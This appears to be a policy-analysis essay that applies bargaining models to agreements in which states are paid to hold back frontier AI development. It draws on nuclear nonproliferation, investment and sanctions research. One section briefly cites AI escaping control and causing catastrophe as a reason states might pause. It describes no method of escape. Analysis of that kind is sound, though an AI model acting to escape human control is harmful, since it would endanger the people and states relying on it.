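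*Give peace a (second) chance* reports that the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes supports these predictions. However, the record contains few programmes, and Coe himself warns that chance strongly affects when a programme makes progress and when its opponent finds out. He also criticises studies that treat each year of a programme as a separate observation, since each year depends heavily on earlier ones. The early-and-late pattern is therefore a plausible warning for AI negotiators rather than a reliable forecast.

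### Paying without knowing how much is enough

A provider also has to guess how badly the recipient wants the forbidden capability. Suppose a keen recipient values breakout at 50 and a reluctant one values it at 20. The keen recipient needs a benefit of 7 a year and the reluctant one needs only 4, but both will claim to need 7.

If restraint is again worth 12 a year to the provider, offering 7 leaves it a sure gain of 5. Offering 4 leaves it a gain of 8, but only if the recipient is reluctant. The provider does better with the higher offer if the chance that the recipient is keen is above 37.5%, though it then overpays every reluctant recipient by 3. Below 37.5%, the provider offers 4, and a keen recipient breaks out even though both sides would have preferred a deal at 7. Starting low and raising the offer later may not solve this, because a keen recipient could break out before the increase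 and a reluctant one would have a reason to hold out for it.

Benson and Wen (2010) analyse this kind of uncertainty in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*. Their recipient is either "motivated" or "normal", and secretly decides whether to arm. The provider then either attacks or offers to pay for verified disarmament. A normal recipient gets nothing from keeping weapons and poses no threat, so the provider would like to pay only motivated ones, but it cannot tell the two types apart.

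The provider makes an offer only in equilibria where it can't predict exactly what each type of recipient will do, and even then it sometimes attacks instead. If the provider were sure to pay, the recipient could collect the payment without arming. But if the provider knew that the recipient was unarmed, it would pay nothing. The payment must be no larger than the expected harm from a motivated recipient's weapons and less than the cost of attacking an armed one. A highly motivated recipient may therefore get no offer because the payment needed is too large, and one that seems unlikely to be motivated may get none because the provider doesn't want to waste money.

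This model also reverses one of Spaniel's results. In his model, a credible threat of attack deters building because the provider can see the recipient start. Benson and Wen's provider can't see this, and the recipient does better in a war if it has already armed, so even a normal recipient will arm if it expects an attack. A provider that uses threats to reduce what it must offer for restraint may therefore provoke the programme it wants to prevent, unless it can tell which recipients are complying well enough to spare them.

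Benson and Wen cite North Korea as a recipient whose ambiguity about its nuclear weapons won it concessions. In the 1993–94 crisis, the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. Officials estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, and the United States instead agreed to provide substantial benefits in the Agreed Framework of 1994. Israel has also been ambiguous about its nuclear weapons, but Washington has not offered it benefits to give them up. Benson and Wen think this is because Washington is less worried about Israel. The comparison fits their model, although the American alliance with Israel could explain the difference on its own.

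In other cases the provider decides it can tolerate a breakout. President Kennedy at first called a Chinese bomb "intolerable". American officials later concluded that the United States could endure the setback, and that an attack would not be worth making without partners. The Soviet Union declined to join one, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The most a provider will pay depends on a similar judgement about how much a breakout would hurt, and it can change during negotiations.

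### Could fear of losing control replace payment?

Nuclear weapons mainly endanger a state's enemies, but an AI system that escapes control could also destroy the state that built it. If governments feared this enough, they might hold back without payment. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest.

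The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a system built by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth less, down to 0 if the winner takes all. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be much greater than 1.

Suppose the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Under the paper's formulas, a mutual pause between two equally capable states is stable if C is at least 1.6. But if C is below about 8.9, a mutual race is also stable, so each state must trust the other to pause. Above that level, each state would rather pause even if its rival raced.

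The problem changes when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. They don't consider payments, but their formulas can be used to calculate how much the leader could offer the laggard to pause too, if the leader paid only when the laggard paused.

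| Cost of a catastrophe, C | Least the laggard needs | Most the leader would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 3.6 | 0 | No payment needed |

Greater fear reduces what the laggard loses by restraining itself and increases what the leader gains from that restraint, so the bargaining range widens until payment becomes unnecessary. But a laggard that was privately afraid would have a reason to hide it. If its C was 3.6 and it could convince the leader that it was 2, it could collect 0.09 for a pause it would have chosen anyway.

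The threshold depends heavily on what "pause" means. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, because one side eventually builds superintelligence safely, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a ban. Two equally capable states each get 0.5 from pausing. If a real halt were worth only 0.2 to each, and the odds for a state that raced stayed the same, C would have to be about 4 for a mutual halt to be stable, compared with 1.6 for a mutual pause.

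The threshold also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers while acknowledging large uncertainty. If racing carried only a 5% risk, the threshold for equal states in the original model would rise to 2.9. The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely and that states choose only once, so it leaves out monitoring and the temptation to resume later.

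The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of government AI safety institutes as evidence that fear is growing. These suggest that concern has spread, but none measures how a government weighs catastrophe against losing a race.

The most important assumption in the bargain with a middle-sized country is that the leader pauses too, since the provider in that bargain has not promised to stop. If the leader keeps racing, the laggard faces most of the danger whatever it does. In the model, its fear of catastrophe, C, must then reach about 16, rather than 3.6, before it holds back without payment. The payment needed to stop it is about 0.07 if C is 0 and still 0.06 if C is 2. This payment is small because the laggard would rarely win, but fear hardly reduces it, so a provider that wants others to hold back out of fear would have to hold back too.

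## Why do benefits stop deterring once they have been delivered?

A recipient deciding whether to break out compares what it could gain with what it could still lose. Benefits it has already received don't enter the comparison unless the provider can take them back. A provider that hands over a generous package at signing therefore keeps no leverage. Under any agreement with a fixed end date, the provider's leverage shrinks each year.

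### A grant, a data centre and a metered service

Suppose the provider can offer a cash grant of 100 at signing, a data centre that it keeps supplied with new chips, or metered access to models on its own machines. The data centre and the metered access are each worth 10 a year, so a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 values each at 100 as well. A recipient that never breaks out has no reason to prefer any of the three.

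Once the grant has arrived, the recipient expects nothing more from the provider. It can get 2 a year from a rival supplier whether it breaks out or not, so the provider has no leverage, and the recipient gains 50 from breakout and loses nothing. Doubling the grant would not change this, but paying it in yearly instalments of 10 would.

A recipient that has been cut off keeps the chips already in the data centre. Suppose new chips stay useful for five years, after which the recipient falls back to 2 a year. If the provider has just replaced every chip, the recipient loses nothing for five years after a breach. This has the same effect as a five-year detection delay, and leverage is only 80 × 0.9⁵, or about 47. The provider would do better to replace a fifth of the chips each year, so that some are always close to the end of their useful life.

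| Benefit | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off | Leverage | Enough to deter a breakout gain of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant of 100 | All of it | 0 | No |
| Data centre, all chips just replaced | Five years of full use | 47 | No |
| Data centre, a fifth of the chips replaced each year | Use that declines over five years | 59 or more | Yes |
| Metered access | Nothing | 80 | Yes |

(The data centre might also help with the breakout itself, which is a separate problem.)

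Foreign investors face the same difficulty with mines and factories. Tomz and Wright (2008) point out that when a state seizes a direct investment, it also takes the future revenue the owners would have earned. The economist Raymond Vernon called the investor's position an "obsolescing bargain" because the host country's bargaining power grows once the investor has sunk its money.

### When the last payment is in sight

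Now suppose the provider offers metered access for a fixed number of years. When the agreement ends, so does the recipient's chance to gain 50 by breaking out, and from then on it gets 2 a year whether or not it kept its promise. If n years of benefits remain, including this year's, keeping the bargain to the end pays at least as well as breaking out now if

(b − v)(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) ≥ K

The left side is the provider's leverage, which in the running example is 80(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

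| Years of benefits left | Leverage |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70 |
| 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 9 | 49 |
| 5 | 33 |
| 1 | 8 |

At least ten years of benefits must remain to outweigh a breakout gain of 50. A 20-year agreement therefore deters breakout at signing, but in its last nine years the recipient would gain more by breaking out than by complying to the end. For the final year's benefit alone to deter breakout in that year, it would have to be 52.

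The recipient may still wait to break out after the tenth-last year has passed. If the 50 will still be available next year, the recipient gains another 8 in benefits by waiting and loses only 5 through delay, so it does best to collect benefits until the final year and break out then. But a recipient with an opportunity that won't last, such as a shipment of smuggled chips, might take it at any time in the last nine years.

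The provider can foresee this. It delivers benefits each year to secure restraint the next year, so it has no reason to deliver them in the final year. In the year before that, it knows that the recipient will break out in the final year whatever happens, so it has no reason to deliver them then either. A recipient that expects no more benefits gains nothing by waiting and breaks out a year sooner. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier year back to the first, however long the agreement is. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, reach the same conclusion about investment. In a known final period the host country would certainly seize the output, so the company would not invest.

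People in experiments respond to a known end, but they seldom reason all the way back from it to the first round. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of a fixed length with games that had the same expected length but ended at random. People cooperated more in the first round when the end was random. In the last round of the fixed games, they cooperated about as little as people who met only once. With experience, they learned to defect in the fixed games.

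*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports a longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier until the trend stopped after about a week, and roughly 40% of the players resisted the trend by continuing to cooperate. According to *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), half a century of evidence is inconclusive on whether experience erodes cooperation in such games. A bargain with a fixed end might therefore work for a while, but a provider should expect trouble in the last years, and it has much more to lose than a laboratory player if the other side defects.

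### Uncertain endings and successor agreements

An uncertain end date prevents the unravelling because there is never a year that both sides know to be the last. Suppose the agreement has a 5% chance of ending after each year, so it lasts 20 years on average. Leverage is then 8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 55, in every year the agreement survives, whereas in a fixed 20-year agreement it starts at 70 and falls to 8. The provider also has a reason to keep providing benefits, since next year's restraint is always likely to be worth having.

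An uncertain end date cannot sustain an agreement that both sides expect to be short. If an agreement has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts five years on average and leverage is only 29. The recipient would then need a benefit of 16 a year, but a provider that values restraint at 12 a year, as in the earlier example, would offer at most 8.6.

A fixed end date can also work if something valuable follows it. In the final year the recipient would lose 8 by breaking out, so a reward of about 47 the following year, given only if it has complied, would make up the rest of the 50 needed to deter it. The reward could be a place in a successor agreement worth at least 6.7 a year indefinitely, compared with 2 for a state that had broken out. The promise of a successor agreement is more believable than the promise of a cash bonus, because by then the provider would already have the restraint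 it was paying for and would be tempted to keep the cash. It would have a reason to honour the successor agreement if it still wanted something from the recipient, such as cooperation on safety.

### Why should rewards come late?

The completion bonus is one way to hold back part of the reward so that the recipient always has something left to lose. Thomas and Worrall's 1994 paper models this for a company that invests in a foreign country. Each year the company chooses how much to invest, and the host country decides whether to take its agreed share of the output or seize all of it. If the country seizes everything, the company never invests there again.

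The company does best to start with a small investment and pay the host nothing at first, while promising it a share later. As the promised payments get closer, the host has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more. In the simplest example, good and bad years are equally likely, and bad years produce no output. With a discount factor of 0.9, the company begins at about 29% of the efficient level of investment. It raises this to 44%, 65% and 98% after successive good years, and then to 100%. The host receives its first payment in the fourth good year.

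Thomas and Worrall cite some evidence that companies behave this way. Chemical firms have spread investments over time, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when host governments made demands. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages, and an executive said the company wanted to make sure "the incentives are still there". But oil prices had also fallen, which was another reason to be cautious.

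Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, shows that the pattern is much more general. In his model, one side must honour the current year's agreement but can refuse to make another, while the other side can break even the current one. He considers efficient self-enforcing agreements, meaning those where no other self-enforcing agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. If the temptation to cheat limits what the two sides can achieve, every such agreement eventually settles into the terms that are best for the side that can cheat.

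Delaying a payment gives the recipient more to lose in the meantime, and it need not make the recipient worse off today if the later payment is large enough. This extra security lets the two sides do more together. In Ray's examples, an employee works longer hours and a borrower gets larger loans as time passes. But if the side that could cheat has all the bargaining power at the start, it gets the best terms immediately, so payments are not delayed.

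In the running example, a benefit of 7 a year is just enough to deter breakout and costs the provider 70 in present value. The provider can gain leverage by starting payments later and paying more each year, while keeping the present value at 70.

| Years without payment | Yearly benefit afterwards | Leverage once payments begin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 58 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 66 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 87 |
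| 5 | 11.9 | 99 |

In each case leverage is 50 at signing and grows as the first payment approaches. After a four-year wait, the bargain could hold even if the breakout gain rose from 50 to 87. A stream with the same initial cost would fail if the gain rose to 51.

### How long can payment wait?

The recipient must believe that the larger payments will come. The provider in the earlier example would pay at most 10.8 a year, so it would honour the plan with a four-year wait but not the one with a five-year wait. Thomas and Worrall find a similar limit. Once the host's expected share reaches its maximum, postponing payment any further would lead the company to break its promise when the payment came due.

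Ray raises the problem for employers, whose profit falls to zero just as the worker's best terms begin. An employer could then fire the worker and start again with a cheaper one, but is less likely to if other workers would hear about it or if replacing the worker is expensive. A provider cannot replace the recipient, since the same country could still break out. Other potential recipients would notice a broken promise, but that matters only if the provider hopes to bargain with them.

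Delaying payments also makes distrust a bigger obstacle, because a recipient that holds back to test the provider's sincerity loses more time before discovering a deception. If the promised stream of payments is worth 80 to the recipient, it must put the chance that the provider is sincere at 41% or more if payments are due from the first year, and at 65% or more if they are due to start two years later.

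Delay also makes it more expensive to pay an impatient government. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.7 needs 17 a year if payments start at once, and about 24 a year if they start a year late. For a provider with a discount factor of 0.9, that year of delay raises the cost from 170 to about 219. Ray notes that research on players with different discount factors supports rewarding the impatient one early, which conflicts with the case for delay. He does not settle which consideration should take priority.

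### AI agreements designed to expire

Most proposed limits on AI development are temporary, so they face some version of the final-year problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that the NATO countries and China agree to a five-year cap on the computation used to train a model. During those years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

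The proposal relies mainly on members' concern for their reputations and includes no stream of benefits. If a provider added benefits worth 10 a year for the five years, their leverage would be 33 at signing and 8 in the last year, far below a lasting breakout gain of 50. A guaranteed two-year extension would raise the final-year figure only to about 22. If the benefits might instead continue indefinitely for members that had complied, a recipient in the fifth year would have to put the chance of that at 58% or more to be deterred. Negotiators would therefore need to settle much of the successor agreement well before the first one ran out.

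A fixed time limit has another weakness, the paper argues, because developers who are confident that the limits will lapse can spend the last years preparing for a burst of development. Preparation makes breakout easier, so the breakout gain may be rising just as leverage is falling. Tying the end of the limits to progress in safety research would, in the paper's view, track the real danger better. It would also make the end date less predictable, but that advantage would fade as the research neared completion and the date became easier to foresee.

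Breakout would be easier to deter in the final years if the recipient could lawfully build the same system after the limits ended and it would still be worth 50 then. By breaking out one year early, the recipient would gain only 5, the value of having the capability a year sooner, and lose 8 in benefits. The provider would still have little reason to make the last payment, though a small final instalment would limit the damage. The gain from breaking out is this small only if an early start brings no lasting advantage. If the first state to build the system could keep its lead permanently, the gain would stay near 50 until the last day of the limits.

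Past treaties give little guidance on how to end such an agreement. The paper examines the main nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, along with the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and finds that none specifies conditions for ending once its purpose is achieved. New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear arms, had a ten-year term, and the two countries extended it by five years only a month before it ran out. Russia suspended its participation during the extension, accusing the United States of not complying. That fits the idea that commitments weaken as a known end approaches, but the war in Ukraine is a simpler explanation.

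## Why do benefits stop deterring once they have been withdrawn?

A benefit that the provider has already withdrawn no longer deters breakout, because the recipient cannot lose it a second time. Governments often cut trade or aid for reasons unrelated to the technology they most want to stop. A provider might suspend some benefits over a border dispute, a tariff or a crackdown on protesters, and later have too few left to withhold to deter breakout.

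In the running example, the recipient gets 10 a year and needs at least 7. The provider can therefore withdraw up to 30% of the benefit for other reasons. Withdrawing the full 30% reduces leverage from 80 to 50, which just matches the breakout gain. If the provider withdraws 40%, leverage falls to 40, and a recipient that has kept its promise would gain 10 by breaking it. If it withdraws everything, leverage is zero.

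A provider that pays the minimum of 7 a year therefore can't use the stream to punish anything except breakout. To be able to withhold 3 a year over other disputes, it has to pay 10.

### Ukraine's trade with Russia

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, estimate how a loss of trade affected the risk of war between Russia and Ukraine. In their model, two countries can settle a dispute with a transfer from one to the other, or they can fight. Each leader has private information about how much a war would hurt, and misstates it to get better terms, so bargaining sometimes fails. If C is the consumption that the two countries together expect to lose in a war, and η measures the uncertainty, the probability of peace is

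(C/η)², up to a maximum of 1

The paper estimates C for each year from 1995 to 2021 by combining trade data with a scenario based on the actual war. In the scenario, Ukraine loses the equivalent of 31% of its GDP and Russia loses 0.16%. Trade between the two falls by 85%, and their trade with everyone else falls by 15%.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. A war would then have disrupted less of its trade, which reduced its expected wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption. But Ukraine also had less reason to make concessions to avoid a war. In the model, the probability of war rose by more than five percentage points, to about 6% in 2021.

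The direction of the effect is more believable than this figure, which depends heavily on one assumption. Mayer and colleagues set η so that the risk of war in 1995 is exactly zero, because Russia, Britain and the United States had just given Ukraine security assurances, which the model assumes everyone believed. That puts 1995 at the very edge of the safe range, so a 3% fall in the combined cost of war creates a 6% risk, since 0.97² is about 0.94. If the safe range had extended 5% below the 1995 cost, the same fall would have left the risk at zero. The model also gives almost no risk of war before 2015, although Russia had already seized Crimea by then, and it assumes that leaders in 2021 foresaw the costs of the war that followed.

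Ukraine's case also differs from a benefits bargain, because the losses that fell were mainly the threatened country's own. The same paper's comparison of conditional and unconditional sanctions is more relevant. If Western governments had credibly announced in 2021 that the sanctions they later imposed in 2022 would take effect only if Russia invaded, the probability of peace would have risen from 94% to 97.5%. Announcing the wider sanctions of 2024 in the same way would have raised it to nearly 100%. But if the same sanctions had applied whether or not Russia invaded, the probability of peace would have fallen slightly, because Russia would already have been living without the Western goods and would have had less to lose from a war. Mayer and colleagues note that the sanctions imposed after Crimea were unconditional in this way, and blame this for the failure to deter the larger war.

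### Why do adversaries gain so little from sanctions?

Sanctions generally have a poor record. Two explanations for this, one based on the relationship between the two countries and the other on which sanctions are ever imposed, are both called the sanctions paradox.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner developed the explanation based on relationships. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), he models two governments that think about future disputes as well as the present one. Suppose a country would lose 10 by making a concession and 15 from sanctions if it refused. If an ally makes the demand, the country concedes. If an adversary makes it, the country also worries that conceding will strengthen the adversary and invite further demands. If that worry adds 8 to the loss from conceding, the total is 18, and the country refuses.

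A government imposing sanctions also treats allies and adversaries differently. It won't accept much harm to itself to punish an ally unless the sanctions are likely to work. It may accept that harm to punish an adversary anyway, because it expects more disputes and wants to be in a stronger position for them. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) concludes that governments often sanction adversaries but seldom win concessions from them. They are reluctant to sanction allies but can win significant concessions when they do. Drezner reported strong statistical support for the model in 1998, and the book adds case studies of Russia's relations with the newly independent states and of American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation on the Korean peninsula.

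A promise not to develop frontier AI could weaken a state in every later dispute. If a recipient lost an extra 3 a year in bargaining strength by showing restraint towards a rival, the smallest benefit that deters breakout would rise from 7 to 10. A provider would therefore have to give a rival more than a friend for the same restraint.

Sanctions against old adversaries may also fail because there is little trade left to cut. In that case, a provider can recover leverage by restoring some of it. Restoring trade will help less if sanctions fail because the target fears the next dispute.

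### Why do the sanctions that work often never happen?

The other explanation is a selection effect. A government that would give in to sanctions does better to give in to the threat and avoid the damage. Sanctions that take effect therefore fall mostly on governments determined to resist. Lacy and Niou reach this result in a game-theoretic model, and add that the threatening government must sometimes impose sanctions even after the threat has failed.

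*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) sets out in full a similar model by Morgan and Miers, which can be used to calculate how large the effect could be. The model begins after one government, the sender, has threatened another, the target.

1. The target concedes or refuses.
2. If it refuses, the sender backs down or imposes sanctions.
3. If the sender imposes sanctions, the target gives in after a short time or holds out for good.

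Weak targets would give in once sanctions began, and tough ones never would, but the sender can't tell them apart. Suppose 70% of targets are weak. The issue is worth 10 to the sender and to a weak target, and 30 to a tough one. Lasting sanctions would cost the sender 4 and the target 24, and short ones a quarter as much.

If weak targets always conceded, the sender would know that any target that refused was tough, and would back down. Weak targets would then have a reason to bluff by refusing. In equilibrium, with these numbers, weak targets refuse 19% of the time, and the sender imposes sanctions on 62.5% of the targets that refuse.

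| Outcome | Out of 1,000 threats |
|---|---|
| Target concedes to the threat | 567 |
| Sender backs down | 162 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target gives in | 83 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and target holds out | 188 |

The sender gets its way in 65% of the disputes, but only 31% of the sanctions it imposes succeed. The 31% figure is close to the 30% or so that Morgan and Kobayashi give for real sanctions. Someone who counted only imposed sanctions would miss 87% of the sender's successes.

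The 31% success rate also doesn't depend on how much the sanctions hurt. If they hurt weak targets twice as much, the sender would need to impose them on only 45% of the targets that refused, because a smaller risk would be enough to discourage bluffing, but 31% of the imposed sanctions would still succeed. We can therefore infer very little from a low success rate about how strong the threat is.

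In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) found strong support for the selection effect in sanctions with economic or regulatory goals, in areas such as American trade disputes, workers' rights and environmental policy. Governments have much less at stake in these areas than in a weapons programme, so he may have found more countries willing to concede to a threat than a provider of benefits would find in a dispute over frontier AI.

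Morgan and Kobayashi are less confident that governments make the calculations in the model. If governments did, threats should work better when sanctions would cost the sender little or when the sender cares more about the issue. Senders should also impose sanctions more often when the expected cost to the target is low. They found no support for these predictions in a large data set of threatened and imposed sanctions. Threats often succeed, they say, but senders and targets seem to pay little attention to each other's costs and aims. They suggest that future research should look instead at legal enforcement and how individual businesses adjust.

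### Weapons programmes that never started

The selection effect is more important for nuclear weapons, because the governments that sanctions deter may never start a programme. In the 1970s the US Congress began passing laws that required penalties for countries that broke nonproliferation rules, which made the American threat more credible. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, examines whether countries that depended on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons afterwards.

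The article finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting one. It draws on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline in new weapons programmes to this deterrent effect. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

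Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on an existing nuclear programme. The sanctions succeeded in three, or about 14%, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in a discussion of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases alone to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slowed down.

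Miller measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country, which together resemble the benefit stream in the AI bargain. Countries with a lot of American support to lose did not seek nuclear weapons. The governments that did were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so cutting them off achieved little.

Dependence might also discourage a weapons programme because a country with American troops on its soil has less need for its own bomb. But American protection was also available before the 1970s laws, and South Korea and Taiwan both began programmes despite it. Miller's case is stronger because it rests on a change over time as well as a comparison between countries.

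But other things changed at about the same time. In the discussion of the book, Julia Macdonald points to the group of nuclear suppliers that began to restrict exports in the mid-1970s, and Fuhrmann points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Miller replies that export controls would have affected all countries, yet the countries that stopped starting programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States. He also notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws mostly weren't. In his statistical model, joining the treaty and depending on the United States each reduced the chance of seeking weapons.

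Jayita Sarkar objects that Washington enforced its rules selectively. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for instance, it overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme and gave the country military aid. Miller accepts that there were exceptions but argues that policy still became much stricter than before 1964. The record probably supports a moderate version of his claim, that the threat of losing American support deterred some dependent countries. Nobody can say exactly how many would otherwise have tried to build a bomb.

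Andrew Coe reads Miller's book as arguing that inducements work less well than sanctions. He replies that inducements should work under conditions that match those for sanctions, when they are generous and depend on compliance. He says the offers Washington made to France and Pakistan had no effect because both countries expected to receive the benefits whether or not they complied. Miller denies making so broad a claim, and agrees that inducements mattered with Iran and might have worked with Pakistan if they had been larger. It remains unclear how often benefits can secure restraint, because neither man has a set of cases in which a generous offer clearly depended on compliance.

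### When does a cut-off change a government's mind?

A government that correctly foresaw the sanctions and went ahead anyway has no reason to give in when they arrive. It will reconsider only if it misjudged something. It may have doubted that the sender would act, underestimated the damage, or believed that the sanctions would come and stay whatever it did.

For example, suppose the recipient in the running example expects to get 6 a year from other sources after a breakout. It thinks it has only 40 to lose, so it breaks out for the gain of 50. It then finds that it gets only 2 a year from those sources. If the breakout gain comes as 5 a year for as long as the recipient keeps the forbidden capability, trading that capability for the old benefits would make it 3 a year better off. It would go back to the bargain if the provider agreed and if it could really give up what it had learned.

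Saunders and colleagues give nuclear examples of the first two mistakes. On Miller's account, South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the American laws of the 1970s, so they didn't expect sanctions and gave way under pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down because broad international sanctions hurt more than they had expected. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan's government may instead have believed the American threats all along but feared that Washington would abandon it whether it complied or not.

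A government with that fear is making the third kind of mistake if the fear is unfounded. More pressure won't help, because the government already expects the worst. It needs a reason to believe that compliance will bring the benefits back.

### Promising to give the benefits back

Withdrawn benefits can deter breakout again if the recipient expects to recover them by complying. Suppose the provider has withdrawn the whole stream over another dispute and promises to restore it in T years, as long as the recipient has kept its restraint. Until then the recipient gets 2 a year from elsewhere whatever it does. If it breaks out now, it loses the future difference of 8 a year, which is worth

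80 × 0.9ᵀ

The promise of restored benefits is worth 52 if they return in four years and 47 if they return in five. A promise that the recipient fully trusts therefore outweighs a breakout gain of 50 if the benefits return within four years.

If the recipient doubts that the benefits will be restored, the wait has to be shorter. The table gives the smallest chance of restoration that makes waiting worthwhile. That chance depends on whether the recipient could still break out for the same 50 if the provider broke its promise.

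| Years until benefits return | Chance needed if breakout remains possible | Chance needed if the opportunity will have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 69% |
| 2 | 39% | 77% |
| 3 | 62% | 86% |
| 4 | 87% | 95% |

A recipient risks little by waiting a year if it can break out later, but it needs to trust the provider far more if it must dismantle its laboratory first or might be attacked while it waits.

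Several governments that gave up weapons programmes would have been wrong to trust such a promise. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works only if the target can avoid them by complying, and that the United States has repeatedly failed to assure targets of this. Iraq dismantled its programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that overthrew him.

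NATO intervened because of Libya's civil war, not its weapons. But a recipient has to consider every reason the provider might have for turning on it. If Qaddafi had kept his programme and built a bomb, NATO might have hesitated, so the capability he gave up may have been worth more to him than the relief he received.

The Iran case comes closer to a benefits bargain. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Trump administration left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was still complying. In her introduction to the discussion of Miller's book, Saunders says the withdrawal showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

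As with false alarms, a benefit of 10 can still deter a breakout when the risk of undeserved withdrawal is as high as about 6.7% a year, if withdrawal also ends the recipient's chance to break out. If withdrawal can happen only at an election held every four years, the chance of it at each election must be below about 20%. Otherwise the recipient would do better to break out in the year before the vote.

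The North Korean case is less clear. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, until the Bush administration abandoned it. North Korea had started a secret enrichment programme, but CNAS notes that the United States had already repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. Each side could reasonably claim that the other had broken the bargain first. These cases show why a government might distrust an American promise, though the article doesn't show that they led any government to refuse a deal.

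Miller suggests ways to make the promise more believable. Presidents could consult Congress more closely and give it an early chance to vote against a deal, so that fewer members would try to undermine it later. The government could offer export credits and guarantees, and say clearly what business is now legal, so that relief arrives quickly. It could also stop making relief depend on progress in unrelated disputes, and might lift some sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons. That would prevent the problem in the running example, where quarrels about other things used up the leverage needed to deter breakout.

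### Chips that China already cannot buy

American controls on AI chips, for example, withhold benefits before any bargain exists. Washington already withholds chips better than the H200, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could threaten to stop licensing the H200, but that threat is weak if Chinese orders are as few as Bessent claims.

Suppose that unrestricted access to American chips would be worth 10 a year to China, that the licensed chips are worth 3, and that China would get 2 a year without either. Threatening to cancel the licences gives Washington leverage of only 10. An offer to lift the controls in return for restraint, and to restore them after a breach, would create leverage of 80 if China believed it. (China's breakout gain is probably far above the 50 of the running example, so even that might not be enough.)

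The controls also slow Chinese AI development directly, which can make up for lost leverage. In the example, the controls remove 70 of leverage, so the chips China can still buy would deter breakout only if the shortage of better ones had also cut its breakout gain from 50 to 10. A government may consider that a good exchange if it is sure the controls will keep China far behind, but if it expects China to catch up anyway, it will have given up leverage for a short delay.

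Lifting the controls may also be worth less to China than avoiding them would have been. Morgan and Kobayashi show that when short sanctions cost almost as much as permanent ones, a target may concede to avoid sanctions but prefer to endure them once they have begun. In their model with the numbers used above, suppose that short sanctions cost a weak target nine tenths of the full 24 instead of a quarter. Once sanctions begin, the target loses 21.6 by giving in and only 14 by holding out. It would still have conceded to the threat, because conceding before sanctions began would have cost it nothing.

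A country that responds to chip controls by building its own chip industry could be in this position. It would have spent money that it couldn't get back if the controls ended, and it would have a domestic substitute for what the provider was offering. Morgan and Kobayashi say that sanctions that can't be reversed make no sense as a bargaining tool. Chip controls become harder to reverse in this sense every year that China invests in alternatives.

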